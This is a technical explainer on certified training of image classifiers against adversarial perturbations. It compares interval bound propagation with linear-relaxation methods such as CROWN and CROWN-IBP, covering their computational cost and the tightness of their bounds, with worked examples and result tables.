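# The cost of computing bounds while training a neural network, and how tight the resulting certificates are

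## What is bounded during training, what it costs and how looseness is measured

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer can later prove how the network behaves on every input in some region. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes a vector of pixel values, returns one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. It computes the logits through a series of layers. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, and an activation function then acts on each entry, or neuron, separately. The usual activation is the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero.

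Researchers compute these bounds because of adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's prediction. They define a small change by fixing a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to each input coordinate. The allowed versions of an image x form a box, the set of all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, common radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The network is robust at x if the true class keeps the highest logit everywhere in the box.

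### Why an attack does not settle the question

The standard way to search the box for a failure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts somewhere in the box, steps repeatedly in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back to the edge whenever a step leaves the box. If PGD finds a misclassified point, the network is not robust, but PGD may miss such points. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a digit eight for which 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts, at ε = 0.1, found only points that the network still labels "eight". An exhaustive search of the same box found a point that the network labels "two".

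Computing the worst case exactly would remove the doubt, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the problem is NP-hard. Exact solvers can need time exponential in the size of the network. Running one is sometimes feasible once, on a finished network, but not at every step of training.

So certified training computes something weaker that takes far less computation. It uses bound propagation, which derives lower and upper limits for each layer's values from the limits for the previous layer. These limits are sound if they are guaranteed to contain every value the network can take on the region. (On a computer, strict soundness also requires rounding lower limits down and upper limits up.) Soundness alone is not enough, since the interval from minus infinity to infinity is also sound. Bounds should also be tight, meaning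 close to the true range, and those far from it are called loose.

### How the bounds enter the loss

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For logits y and true class t, it equals ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes i. The loss increases with each difference yᵢ − yₜ. If bound propagation gives an upper bound on every difference over the whole box, substituting those bounds into the formula gives the robust loss, which is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

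*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) relates three losses. The loss at the worst point an attack has found is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most the robust loss. Adversarial training reduces the lower bound by training on the points that PGD finds. Certified training in its original form reduces the upper bound, which ensures that the true worst-case loss is low when the bound is low. Many current methods combine the two bounds.

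Starting with the full ε from the first step works badly, because the bounds of an untrained network are enormous. Gowal and colleagues therefore minimise κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the robust loss, with κ falling from 1 to 1/2 while ε climbs from zero to its target. At ε = 0 the box is a single point and the two losses coincide, so training begins as ordinary training. The phase in which ε rises is the warm-up. (Kaulen and colleagues use "ramp-up" for it and keep "warm-up" for a few ordinary epochs beforehand.)

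When gradient descent changes the weights to lower the robust loss, it can make the network more robust, or it can tighten the bounds on the true worst case without changing the worst case itself. Much of the debate over certified training is about how much of each happens.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest bound propagation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one independent interval per neuron. Take a layer whose inputs lie in a box with centre μ and radius r, both vectors. After the affine map the outputs lie in a box with

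centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre is just the ordinary output for the middle of the box. As for the radius, input j can move by at most rⱼ, which moves output i by at most |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, and in the worst case all the inputs move output i the same way at once.

ReLU never decreases, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. When l is negative and u is positive, the neuron may be on for some inputs in the box and off for others, and it is called unstable. The next layer uses the centre and radius of the new interval. Each affine layer needs two matrix multiplications, one with W and one with |W|, whereas working with the ends directly would take four.

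Subtracting the lower limit of the true-class logit yₜ from the upper limit of a wrong-class logit yᵢ gives an upper limit on yᵢ − yₜ. Gowal and colleagues get a slightly tighter limit, with negligible extra computation, by merging the subtraction into the last affine layer before applying the rule. For example, suppose a hidden neuron h lies in [0, 2], the true class has logit 2h and a wrong class has logit h. The separate intervals are [0, 4] for the true class and [0, 2] for the wrong class, so the upper limit on the difference is 2. Merging gives h − 2h = −h, so the upper limit is 0.

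### Two neurons, worked by hand

That small saving comes from remembering that two quantities depend on the same thing. IBP does not do so anywhere else, and a network with two hidden neurons is enough to see the damage. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = h₁ + h₂.

The input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). Both rows of |W| are (1, 1), so before the ReLU each neuron has centre 0 and radius 2, which gives the interval [−2, 2]. The ReLU maps this interval to [0, 2]. The output is the sum of the two neurons, so IBP bounds it by [0, 4].

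Now the true range:

- When both neurons are on, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- When only h₁ is on, the output is x₁ + x₂, again at most 2.
- When only h₂ is on, it is x₁ − x₂, at most 2.
- When both are off, it is 0.

The output therefore covers [0, 2], half the width of the IBP interval.

The bound becomes loose only at the last step, when the two hidden intervals are added. Those intervals are exact, because each neuron reaches every value in [0, 2]. But h₁ reaches 2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, so an output of 4 would need x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The intervals don't include the fact that the neurons share their inputs, so their sum is computed as if both neurons could peak together.

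The bound is still loose without the ReLU. The output is then 2x₁, which has range [−2, 2], but IBP gives [−4, 4]. In the exact calculation, +x₂ and −x₂ cancel. IBP misses this because it takes absolute values at each layer, which removes the opposite signs.

Whether this looseness matters depends on the margin. If the prediction changes only when the output passes 5, the interval [0, 4] proves robustness as well as [0, 2] would. If it changes at 3, the network is robust but IBP cannot prove it. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a similar two-class network. Its logit difference never exceeds −0.3, so the network is robust, but the IBP upper bound is 0.6. The true worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^−0.3), about 0.55, while the robust loss computed from the IBP bound is ln(1 + e^0.6), about 1.04. Gradient descent would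 minimize the full 1.04, nearly half of which comes from the looseness of the bounds.

### Putting a number on looseness

Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness as the width of the optimal output interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. In the worked example, it is 2/4 = 0.5. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that the IBP interval is far wider than the optimal one. Some earlier work used "tightness" for the width of the IBP interval itself. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes that width ten times larger but doesn't change the ratio.

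The optimal width is as hard to compute as the exact worst case, so Mao and colleagues use an approximation based on how fast the two intervals grow as the box around an input expands from a single point. This works because no ReLU switches in a small enough box, so the network is an affine map there. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the approximation was off by at most 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05 and by 2.2% at twice that radius.

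Looseness varies from input to input. Near the point (0.5, 0) in the worked example, both neurons are on and the tightness is again 0.5. With ε = 0.1 around (0, 0.5), the second neuron stays off, so h₂ is 0, h₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7], and IBP returns the exact interval, [0.3, 0.7].

A cruder measure of looseness counts images instead of comparing intervals. Gowal and colleagues took networks trained with IBP and computed the share of CIFAR-10 test images that they could not prove robust, once with IBP alone and once with a solver designed to be exact. At ε = 2/255 the shares were 55.88% and 49.98%, so IBP failed on about 590 of the 10,000 images only because its bounds were loose. At ε = 8/255 the shares were 68.44% and 67.96%. An image count measures what people care about, but it also depends on how far the predictions lie from the decision boundary, so it can miss very loose intervals when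 those margins are large.

### What certified accuracy promises

Papers in this field report two main figures. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the network is correct under every allowed perturbation. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, because a better verifier can prove more inputs for the same weights, and inputs on which the verifier times out count as failures.

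The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For the IBP network of Gowal and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD produced errors on 65.23% of the test images, and the verifier could not certify 67.96%. That leaves 273 of the 10,000 images on which the network's robustness is unknown.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that a certificate proves only that the prediction stays constant near an input, not that the prediction is right. A classifier that gives every input the same answer can be certified at every point. Certified accuracy on a test set counts only correct predictions, but checking correctness requires labels, which a deployed system does not have. The input it receives may already be an adversarial example, and the wrong prediction for that input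 can still have a valid certificate.

The guarantee also covers only inputs inside the box. Slightly rotating or shifting an image can change many pixels by far more than 8/255, and repainting a single pixel can change that pixel by as much. The guarantee doesn't cover tampering with the training data either. Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certificates may do harm, since attackers can use them to rule out places to search, and operators can become overconfident and drop other protections. They concede that a partial guarantee is still better than none. Their concern is mostly with how people present and understand the guarantee, and they don't dispute the mathematics of the bounds.

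### What the bounds cost

Overhead is the extra training time that bound computation causes, divided by the time without it. An overhead of 2 means that training takes three times as long. Gowal and colleagues timed their smallest network on MNIST with one graphics processor (GPU):

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Extra time ÷ standard time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5 | 0 |
| IBP | 3.5 | 1.3 |
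| Adversarial, seven PGD steps | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Linear relaxation, with random projections | 120 | 79 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Adversarial training computes no bounds, so its 4.7 is not strictly an overhead, but it shows that IBP took less time than running the attack. The last row is a method by Wong and colleagues that uses linear relaxation, which encloses each activation between two straight lines so that bounds become linear functions of the input. Its timing already includes random projections, an approximation meant to speed up the method. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) puts the slowdown from such methods as high as a factor of hundreds, which is plausible given a factor of 80 on a very small network.

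Computing bounds during training takes memory as well as time. Memory is the stricter limit, because a slow run can still finish, but one that does not fit on the GPU cannot start. IBP stores two numbers per neuron, whereas an ordinary pass stores one. Linear relaxations need coefficients that relate neurons to the inputs. Gowal and colleagues could not scale the method of Wong and colleagues beyond a network with 47,000 hidden neurons, but they trained one with 1.8 million using IBP.

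Total training time also depends on the length of the schedule. According to Kaulen and colleagues, early IBP training needed hundreds of warm-up epochs to stay stable. If the bounds make each epoch take 2.3 times as long and the warm-up doubles the number of epochs, training takes 4.6 times as long, an overhead of 3.6. Time per step doesn't reflect the extra epochs, and papers that compare methods on different schedules can overstate or understate a method's overhead.

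Tuning multiplies the compute needed for training. Certified training has settings that ordinary training lacks, such as how κ changes during training, the length of the warm-up, and a training ε that may exceed the one used for testing, and these settings interact. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials per benchmark, each of them a training run. CTBench, an earlier effort to compare methods fairly, used up to 250. Kaulen and colleagues also show that much of the literature chose settings using the test set. When they instead tuned on separate validation data for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method performed worse. Their results varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of up to about half a percentage point, so a published gain of that size is weak evidence that a method is better.

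Verification happens after training, so it does not count toward the training overhead. Branch-and-bound verification gives a precise answer by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. Checking the networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected for two recent training methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 and 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 and 227 hours without changing the comparison between methods. There was less room to cut the tuning budget, because results kept improving up to the last trials.

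### Depth, order and the value of tighter bounds

With IBP, each extra layer adds two matrix multiplications, so the overhead per step relative to ordinary training should stay roughly constant as a network gets deeper. The bounds, however, can get much looser. If the mixing step of the worked example, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), is applied repeatedly without ReLUs, the propagation tightness is 1/2 after two rounds, 1/4 after four and 1/16 after eight. Real networks are less regular, and training also affects tightness, but the example shows why depth can make bounds that take little compute too loose to be useful.

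The cost of computing bounds also depends on the activation function. The rule for ReLU relies on the function never decreasing. Polynomial activations, which some networks learn in place of ReLU, can change direction inside an interval. For example, z² equals 1 at both ends of [−1, 1] and drops to 0 in between. A polynomial of order n can change direction up to n − 1 times, so the work of bounding each neuron may grow with the order as well as with the number of layers. Networks with Bernstein activations, which are polynomials defined on a fixed interval, cannot run without bounds on the range of each layer.

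Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still find the best certified networks among methods that train with IBP, the loosest bounds in common use. This is surprising because tighter bounds give a robust loss closer to the true worst case, which seems a better objective to minimise.

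## 2017 to 2019: from linear relaxations to interval bounds

The first methods for training deep networks against computed bounds used much tighter bounds than IBP, in the hope that more of each training step would go into making the network robust and less into tightening the bounds.

Early results seemed to show that better certified accuracy required verification procedures that used more computation. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, first circulated in 2017, Wong and Kolter (2018) compared their bounds with cruder ones that only limit how far each layer can stretch a perturbation. The cruder bounds were typically looser by many orders of magnitude. Gowal and colleagues, who later argued the opposite, also described the early results this way.

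### Enclosing a ReLU in a triangle

Wong and Kolter start from an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between a negative l and a positive u. Over this interval the graph of the ReLU is a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing it is the triangle with those three corners. The output h then satisfies three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

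A ReLU that is always on or always off needs no triangle, because its graph over the interval is already a straight line.

The triangle has area |l|u/2, so doubling both l and u quadruples it. The intermediate bounds matter so much because a loose interval at one layer produces large triangles there, which loosen the intervals at the next layer, and so on to the output.

Once a triangle has replaced every unstable ReLU, all the constraints on the network are linear. Finding the smallest margin between the true class and a wrong class is then a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard solvers handle reliably. If the smallest margin is positive for every wrong class, the network is robust at that image. But the program has a variable for every activation in the network, and training would require solving one program per wrong class, for every image, at every step.

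### A bound without solving the program

Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using duality. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual. When the original problem is a minimisation, any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the true minimum, so the bound is sound even if the point isn't optimal.

They show that the dual has the form of a network almost identical to the one that computes gradients in ordinary training. The only freedom is one number between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. They fix that number at u/(u − l), and a single backward pass through the network then gives the bound. The pass starts from the weights that define the margin and multiplies them back through each layer. At every unstable neuron it scales the coefficient by u/(u − l), and at every neuron that is always off it sets the coefficient to zero. It ends with one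 coefficient aᵢ for each input pixel. The result is

margin ≥ (margin of the linearised network at x) − ε Σ|aᵢ| − Σ|lⱼ||cⱼ|.

The middle term is the most that a perturbation of size ε can lower a linear function. The last sum, over the unstable neurons with a negative scaled coefficient cⱼ, accounts for the height of their triangles.

The formula needs the limits l and u for every hidden neuron, and finding them takes most of the computation. Wong and Kolter work layer by layer, treating each neuron as if it were the output and applying the same bound. This requires two large sets of passes. The first sends an identity matrix through the network to obtain the coefficients aᵢ, which amounts to one pass per input dimension, or 784 for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The second obtains the triangle terms and needs one pass for every unstable neuron, starting at that neuron's layer.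 Wong and Kolter call this "the poorest-scaling aspect of our approach".

### What the dual bound bought

Their MNIST network had two small convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer of 100 neurons. At ε = 0.1 it reached a standard accuracy of 98.20% and a certified accuracy of 94.18%. PGD found errors on 4.11% of the test images, so under 2% were neither certified nor misclassified under the attack. An ordinary network of the same design had a standard accuracy of 98.93%, but PGD found errors on 81.68% of the images and the bound certified none. The only other certified result available for comparison, from a method limited to two-layer networks, guaranteed an error of at most 35%.

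Robust training reduced standard accuracy more on harder data. On Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing instead of digits, it lowered standard accuracy from 90.64% to 78.27%, with a certified accuracy of 65.47%.

The MNIST run took about five hours for 100 epochs on one GPU, or three minutes per epoch. Wong and Kolter said this was two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. They considered the method completely infeasible for images as large as ImageNet's.

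*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reduces computation by estimating sums of the form Σ|aᵢ|, which are slow to compute exactly. The method draws random numbers Rᵢ from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, and computes Σ aᵢRᵢ. This result follows a Cauchy distribution with a spread of Σ|aᵢ|. The median of its absolute value equals that spread, so the median of |Σ aᵢRᵢ| over r draws estimates Σ|aᵢ|. Passing r random vectors through the network gives these draws without computing the individual coefficients aᵢ, so r passes replace hundreds or thousands. Computation then grows linearly with the number of hidden neurons instead of quadratically.

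An estimate can fall below the true value, so it isn't a sound bound. That is acceptable during training, where the loss only has to provide a useful gradient, but certifying the finished network still requires the full computation.

The saving let Wong and colleagues train residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they lowered the certified error, the share of test images without a certificate, from 80% to 36.4% with a cascade, a chain of several classifiers. Their best single network reached 46.11%. In timings by Gowal and colleagues, training with 50 random projections still took about 80 times as long as ordinary training.

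### Carrying lines back to the input

Two methods for checking finished networks reached similar bounds by a more direct route. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced Fast-Lin, which encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is uz/(u − l). To bound a neuron in a deep layer, the method works as follows:

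1. Write the neuron as a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs in the layer before it.
2. For an upper bound, replace each output that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight with its lower line. For a lower bound, do the reverse.
3. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of ReLU outputs one layer further back. Substitute them and collect the coefficients.
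4. Repeat until only the input pixels remain, then take the largest or smallest value of the linear function over the box. This is its value at the centre, plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

The lines at each layer depend on that layer's bounds l and u, so the whole procedure has to run for each layer in turn, starting with the first. The slopes match those from Wong and Kolter's choice of dual point, and both derivations lead to the same bound.

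Fast-Lin's certified radius is the largest ε for which it can prove robustness. On small networks, this radius was two to three times smaller than the exact value, and Fast-Lin ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver. Weng and colleagues also proved a limit on fast methods for perturbations whose absolute changes add up to at most a fixed amount. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 0.99 ln N of the exact radius for a network of N neurons.

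In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel. Their method, CROWN, keeps the upper line but allows any lower line az with a between 0 and 1. It picks a = 1 when u is at least |l|, and a = 0 otherwise. The area between the ReLU and the lower line is l²/2 for a = 1 and u²/2 for a = 0, so this rule picks the smaller of the two areas. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN's average certified radius was 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, but it took 16.7 seconds per image on one processor core, compared with 9.0 for Fast-Lin. CROWN also handles any other activation that two straight lines can enclose, and Zhang and colleagues worked out the lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan.

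### The two neurons again

The two-neuron network from the worked example shows what the lines add. Both neurons have inputs in [−2, 2], so each upper line is (z + 2)/2. Adding them gives

(x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen when IBP adds two separate intervals. Since x₁ is at most 1, the upper bound is 3. The exact maximum is 2 and the IBP bound is 4, so the lines remove half of the error. The remaining error comes from the triangles. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, each neuron outputs 1, but its upper line equals 1.5.

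Without the ReLUs, backward linear bounds would be exact, because they multiply the weight matrices together before taking absolute values, which lets opposite signs cancel. Repeating the mixing step eight times would add no looseness, whereas it leaves IBP with a propagation tightness of 1/16.

Both linear methods give a looser lower bound than IBP in this example. The Fast-Lin lower lines are z/2, which add up to x₁ and give a lower bound of −1. CROWN's rule sets a = 1 because u equals |l|, so its lower lines add up to 2x₁, which has a minimum of −2. IBP gives the exact lower bound, 0. Linear bounds are therefore not always tighter than interval bounds, and it can be worth computing both and keeping the tighter limit on each side. Here that gives [0, 3].

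### Counting the operations

In a network with n inputs and m layers of n neurons each, an ordinary forward pass multiplies a vector by m matrices of size n × n, which takes mn² multiplications.

To bound the n neurons of layer k, the backward procedure starts with an n × n matrix of coefficients, one row per neuron. It multiplies this matrix by the weight matrices of the k − 1 earlier layers, and each product takes n³ multiplications. Bounding all m layers takes m(m − 1)/2 matrix products, or about m²n³/2 multiplications. Zhang and colleagues give the same growth rate. Wong and Kolter's procedure does the products in a different order and reaches the same total if every neuron is unstable, but it takes less work when many neurons are stable.

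The random projections replace the n rows with r random vectors. Each layer adds its own set of vectors, which then pass through all the later layers, so the number of passes through layers still grows with the square of the depth.

| Computation for one image | Multiplications | With m = 7, n = 1,024 | Relative to a forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | mn² | 7.3 million | 1 |
| IBP | 2mn² | 15 million | 2 |
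| Random projections, r = 50 | about rm²n²/2 | 1.3 billion | about 175 |
| Linear bounds on all layers | about m²n³/2 | 26 billion | about 3,600 |

With the exact sum, the last ratio is 3,072. CROWN needs about twice that because its upper and lower bounds have different coefficients. Operation counts predict running time only roughly. According to the formula, going from seven layers of 1,024 neurons to six layers of 2,048 should multiply the work by 5.9, but the average time Zhang and colleagues report for CROWN rose only by a factor of 3, from 16.7 to 49.3 seconds. Part of the difference comes from the first layer, whose 3,072 inputs account for a larger share of the work in the narrower network.

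The matrices also have to fit in memory, and the images in a batch cannot share coefficients because each image has its own set of unstable neurons. If training keeps all 21 coefficient matrices of the seven-layer network to compute gradients, each image needs about 88 megabytes, compared with 57 kilobytes for its IBP limits. A batch of 100 images needs nearly 9 gigabytes for the matrices.

A convolutional layer connects each neuron to a small patch of the layer before it, so a forward pass needs few multiplications per neuron, but the network has many more neurons. The medium network of Gowal and colleagues has 47,000 hidden neurons and only 1.2 million weights, whereas the fully connected example has about 7,000 neurons and 7.3 million weights. The ratio of the computation for linear bounds to that for a forward pass is roughly half the number of neurons, so for the medium network it could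 approach 23,500. The actual ratio is lower because the coefficients of a neuron in an early layer cover only a small patch of the image, though the patch grows with each layer that the calculation passes back through. IBP still takes twice the computation of a forward pass.

### Training with intervals

Two groups trained networks with interval bounds in 2018. Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev built DiffAI on abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once and encloses the results in a simple shape. When the shape is a box, the calculation is the same as interval bound propagation (IBP). DiffAI can also use zonotopes, which record some of the dependence between neurons and so give tighter bounds but take more computation. It made these calculations differentiable so that gradient descent could train networks against the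 resulting bounds.

Since the overhead with boxes doesn't grow with depth, researchers soon trained much deeper networks. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) report in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* that the first attempts at provable training had stopped at two convolutional layers. They extended DiffAI to train the standard architectures ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, which have 34 and 100 layers, partly by letting the user adjust the precision of the bounds from layer to layer.

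Gowal and colleagues used plain interval bound propagation (IBP) and concentrated on making the training work. They report that applying IBP naively gives unstable results. Their training differed from DiffAI's in using the cross-entropy loss, merging the last layer into the margin, and raising ε gradually.

The schedule was essential. On MNIST, training ran for 60,000 steps, with ε held at 0 for the first 2,000 and then raised linearly over the next 10,000. Without this warm-up, no network trained at a target ε of 0.4 got above 11.35% accuracy, about what it would score by giving the same answer for every image. On CIFAR-10, training ran for 100,000 steps, with ε held at 0 for the first 5,000 and then raised over the next 50,000 to a final value 10% larger than the radius used for testing.

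The other two changes helped less, and they helped small networks most. Again on MNIST at 0.4, the two together lowered the median certified error from 30.09% to 24.94% for the smallest network and from 18.32% to 16.33% for the largest.

### Results against the relaxation methods

Gowal and colleagues compared their networks with the published results of Wong and colleagues, and they also retrained networks with that method themselves. They checked the IBP networks and the retrained networks with an exact solver, under a limit of ten minutes per image. The table gives certified accuracy for single networks:

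| Data and radius | IBP | Wong and colleagues, published | Same method, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.77% | 96.33% | 96.99% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.95% | 56.90% | 73.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.02% | 53.89% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.04% | 21.78% | 20.79% |

IBP's advantage is largest at large radii. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the methods are close. They are also close on Street View house numbers at 0.01, with 62.40% for IBP and 62.04% for the retrained relaxation method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the published relaxation result is better by almost four points.

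The relaxation method also lost far more standard accuracy at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the retrained network classified 28.97% of the unperturbed images correctly, compared with 49.49% for IBP and 83.34% for an ordinary network.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds, because the best IBP networks on CIFAR-10 had 230,000 hidden neurons, too many for the relaxation method. With the medium network for both methods, certified accuracy at 2/255 was 45.22% for IBP and 53.41% for the published relaxation result, even though the relaxation figure came from a looser verifier than the exact solver used for IBP. At 8/255, IBP was ahead with the same network, at 27.67% compared with 16.57%. So IBP caught up at small radii mainly because it needs less computation, which allowed a larger network.

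The training budgets also differed. The IBP networks for CIFAR-10 trained for 3,200 epochs on 32 specialised processors, while the retrained relaxation networks followed the schedule originally proposed for their method. Even with 350 epochs and a smaller batch, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 28.30% at 8/255, compared with 21.78% for Wong and colleagues.

DiffAI also used intervals, but its best certified accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3 was 82.0%, ten points below that of Gowal and colleagues, though DiffAI's figure comes from only 500 test images. The loss and training schedule probably account for much of the difference.

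### Why the result was surprising

Gowal and colleagues found that training a network with a loss built on IBP bounds changes the network so that the bounds become tighter. This matters because IBP gives very loose bounds for most networks, and loose bounds are a poor guide to the true worst case. They illustrated the effect with a network that had three hidden layers of 100 neurons each and learned to classify 13 points in the plane. At the start of training, the IBP box around the network's outputs was far larger than the region the outputs could reach. After 800 steps, the box fit that region much more closely.

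The MNIST networks show the same effect. At a radius of 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.79% of the test images and the exact solver certified 91.95%, a difference of 16 images in 10,000. At the same radius, the relaxation method's published figure, computed with its own bounds, is 16 percentage points below the exact solver's figure for the retrained network. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different networks, but it suggests that the relaxation's bounds, though supposedly tighter, were looser than IBP's on the networks that each method produced. A bound's tightness on an arbitrary network is a poor guide to its tightness after training. Researchers later investigated why tighter relaxations often produced less robust networks even when computation was not an obstacle.

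IBP takes so little computation that Gowal and colleagues could also try data that had previously been impractical. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, at a radius of 1/255, they certified 6.13% of the validation images, compared with the 0.1% that guessing among a thousand classes would get right. Standard accuracy was only 15.96%, against 51.16% for ordinary training. The exact solver was too slow for a network of this size, so the certified figure relies on IBP alone.

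Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their networks were extremely sparse and concluded that IBP training strongly limits what a network can represent. A larger network partly makes up for this, but its intermediate intervals can explode early in training. They suggested using tighter but slower bounds only in that early phase. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* implemented this idea in 2019 with its method, CROWN-IBP.

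## 2019 to 2021: tighter bounds during warm-up, and shorter warm-ups

Most of CROWN's computation goes into bounding the hidden neurons, since a network can have thousands of them but often has only ten outputs. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses IBP to bound the hidden neurons and CROWN's backward pass to bound only the outputs.

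### One backward pass from the outputs

CROWN-IBP bounds a network as follows:

1. Run IBP forward to get limits l and u for every hidden neuron.
2. Use these limits to draw CROWN's two lines around each unstable ReLU.
3. Start from the weights that define the margins between the true class and each wrong class, and carry the coefficients back to the input.

The result is a lower bound on each margin. IBP is exact for the inputs of the first hidden layer, because they come from a single affine map, with no earlier layer whose dependencies IBP could ignore. So on a network with one hidden layer, such as the two-neuron example, CROWN-IBP gives the same bounds as CROWN. From the second hidden layer on, the IBP limits are usually wider than CROWN's, which makes the triangles larger and the final bound looser.

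With K classes there are K − 1 margins, so the backward pass carries K − 1 rows of coefficients. In the fully connected example with seven layers of 1,024 neurons and ten classes, IBP takes as many multiplications as two forward passes and the backward pass takes as many as nine more, for a total of 11 compared with about 3,600 for linear bounds on all layers. The work also grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. The coefficients for one image take about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 88 megabytes for linear bounds on all layers.

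CROWN-IBP also makes better use of GPUs than a full relaxation does on convolutional networks. A full relaxation multiplies convolutions together, and existing programs do this by writing out at least one of them as a large matrix, which GPUs handle poorly. CROWN-IBP starts from the small last layer, so it can pass that layer's few rows back through each convolution with a standard GPU operation.

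### Moving from the linear bound to IBP

During the warm-up, CROWN-IBP computes both bounds on each margin and trains on a weighted average of them:

margin bound = β × (linear bound) + (1 − β) × (IBP bound).

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the robust loss stays sound. If IBP gives −40 for a margin and the linear bound gives −2, then a weight of β = 0.9 on the linear bound gives −5.8. Zhang and colleagues lower β from 1 to 0 while ε rises to its target. After that, training uses only IBP and no longer needs the backward pass that computes the linear bound.

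They expected the linear bound to help most at the start, when IBP's intervals are so wide that the robust loss does little to guide the optimiser. In their measurements, the gap between the two bounds was indeed large when ε began to rise, and it had almost closed by the end of the warm-up because the network had adapted to IBP.

Zhang and colleagues dropped the linear bound after warm-up for two reasons. First, IBP had already produced better networks than linear relaxations at large radii. Second, when they trained a small MNIST network with the relaxation of Wong and colleagues, the norm of a layer's weights never grew, and once ε passed about 0.2, the norm began to shrink and the certified error began to rise. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that the relaxation over-regularises the network, keeping its weights too small for good classification.

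Linear bounds also work badly on networks trained with IBP. For one small MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, IBP failed to certify 10.68% of the test images and CROWN failed on 65.26%, because the network had learned weights that suit interval bounds.

### Certified errors against IBP

Zhang and colleagues trained the largest architecture of Gowal and colleagues with both methods, using three schedules for κ, the weight on the ordinary loss. The table gives each method's lowest certified error and the standard error of the same network, the share of unperturbed images it misclassifies.

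| Data and radius | IBP, certified error | CROWN-IBP, certified error | IBP, standard error | CROWN-IBP, standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.75% | 2.24% | 1.08% | 1.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% | 2.12% | 1.82% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% | 2.74% | 2.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% | 39.22% | 28.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% | 58.43% | 54.02% |
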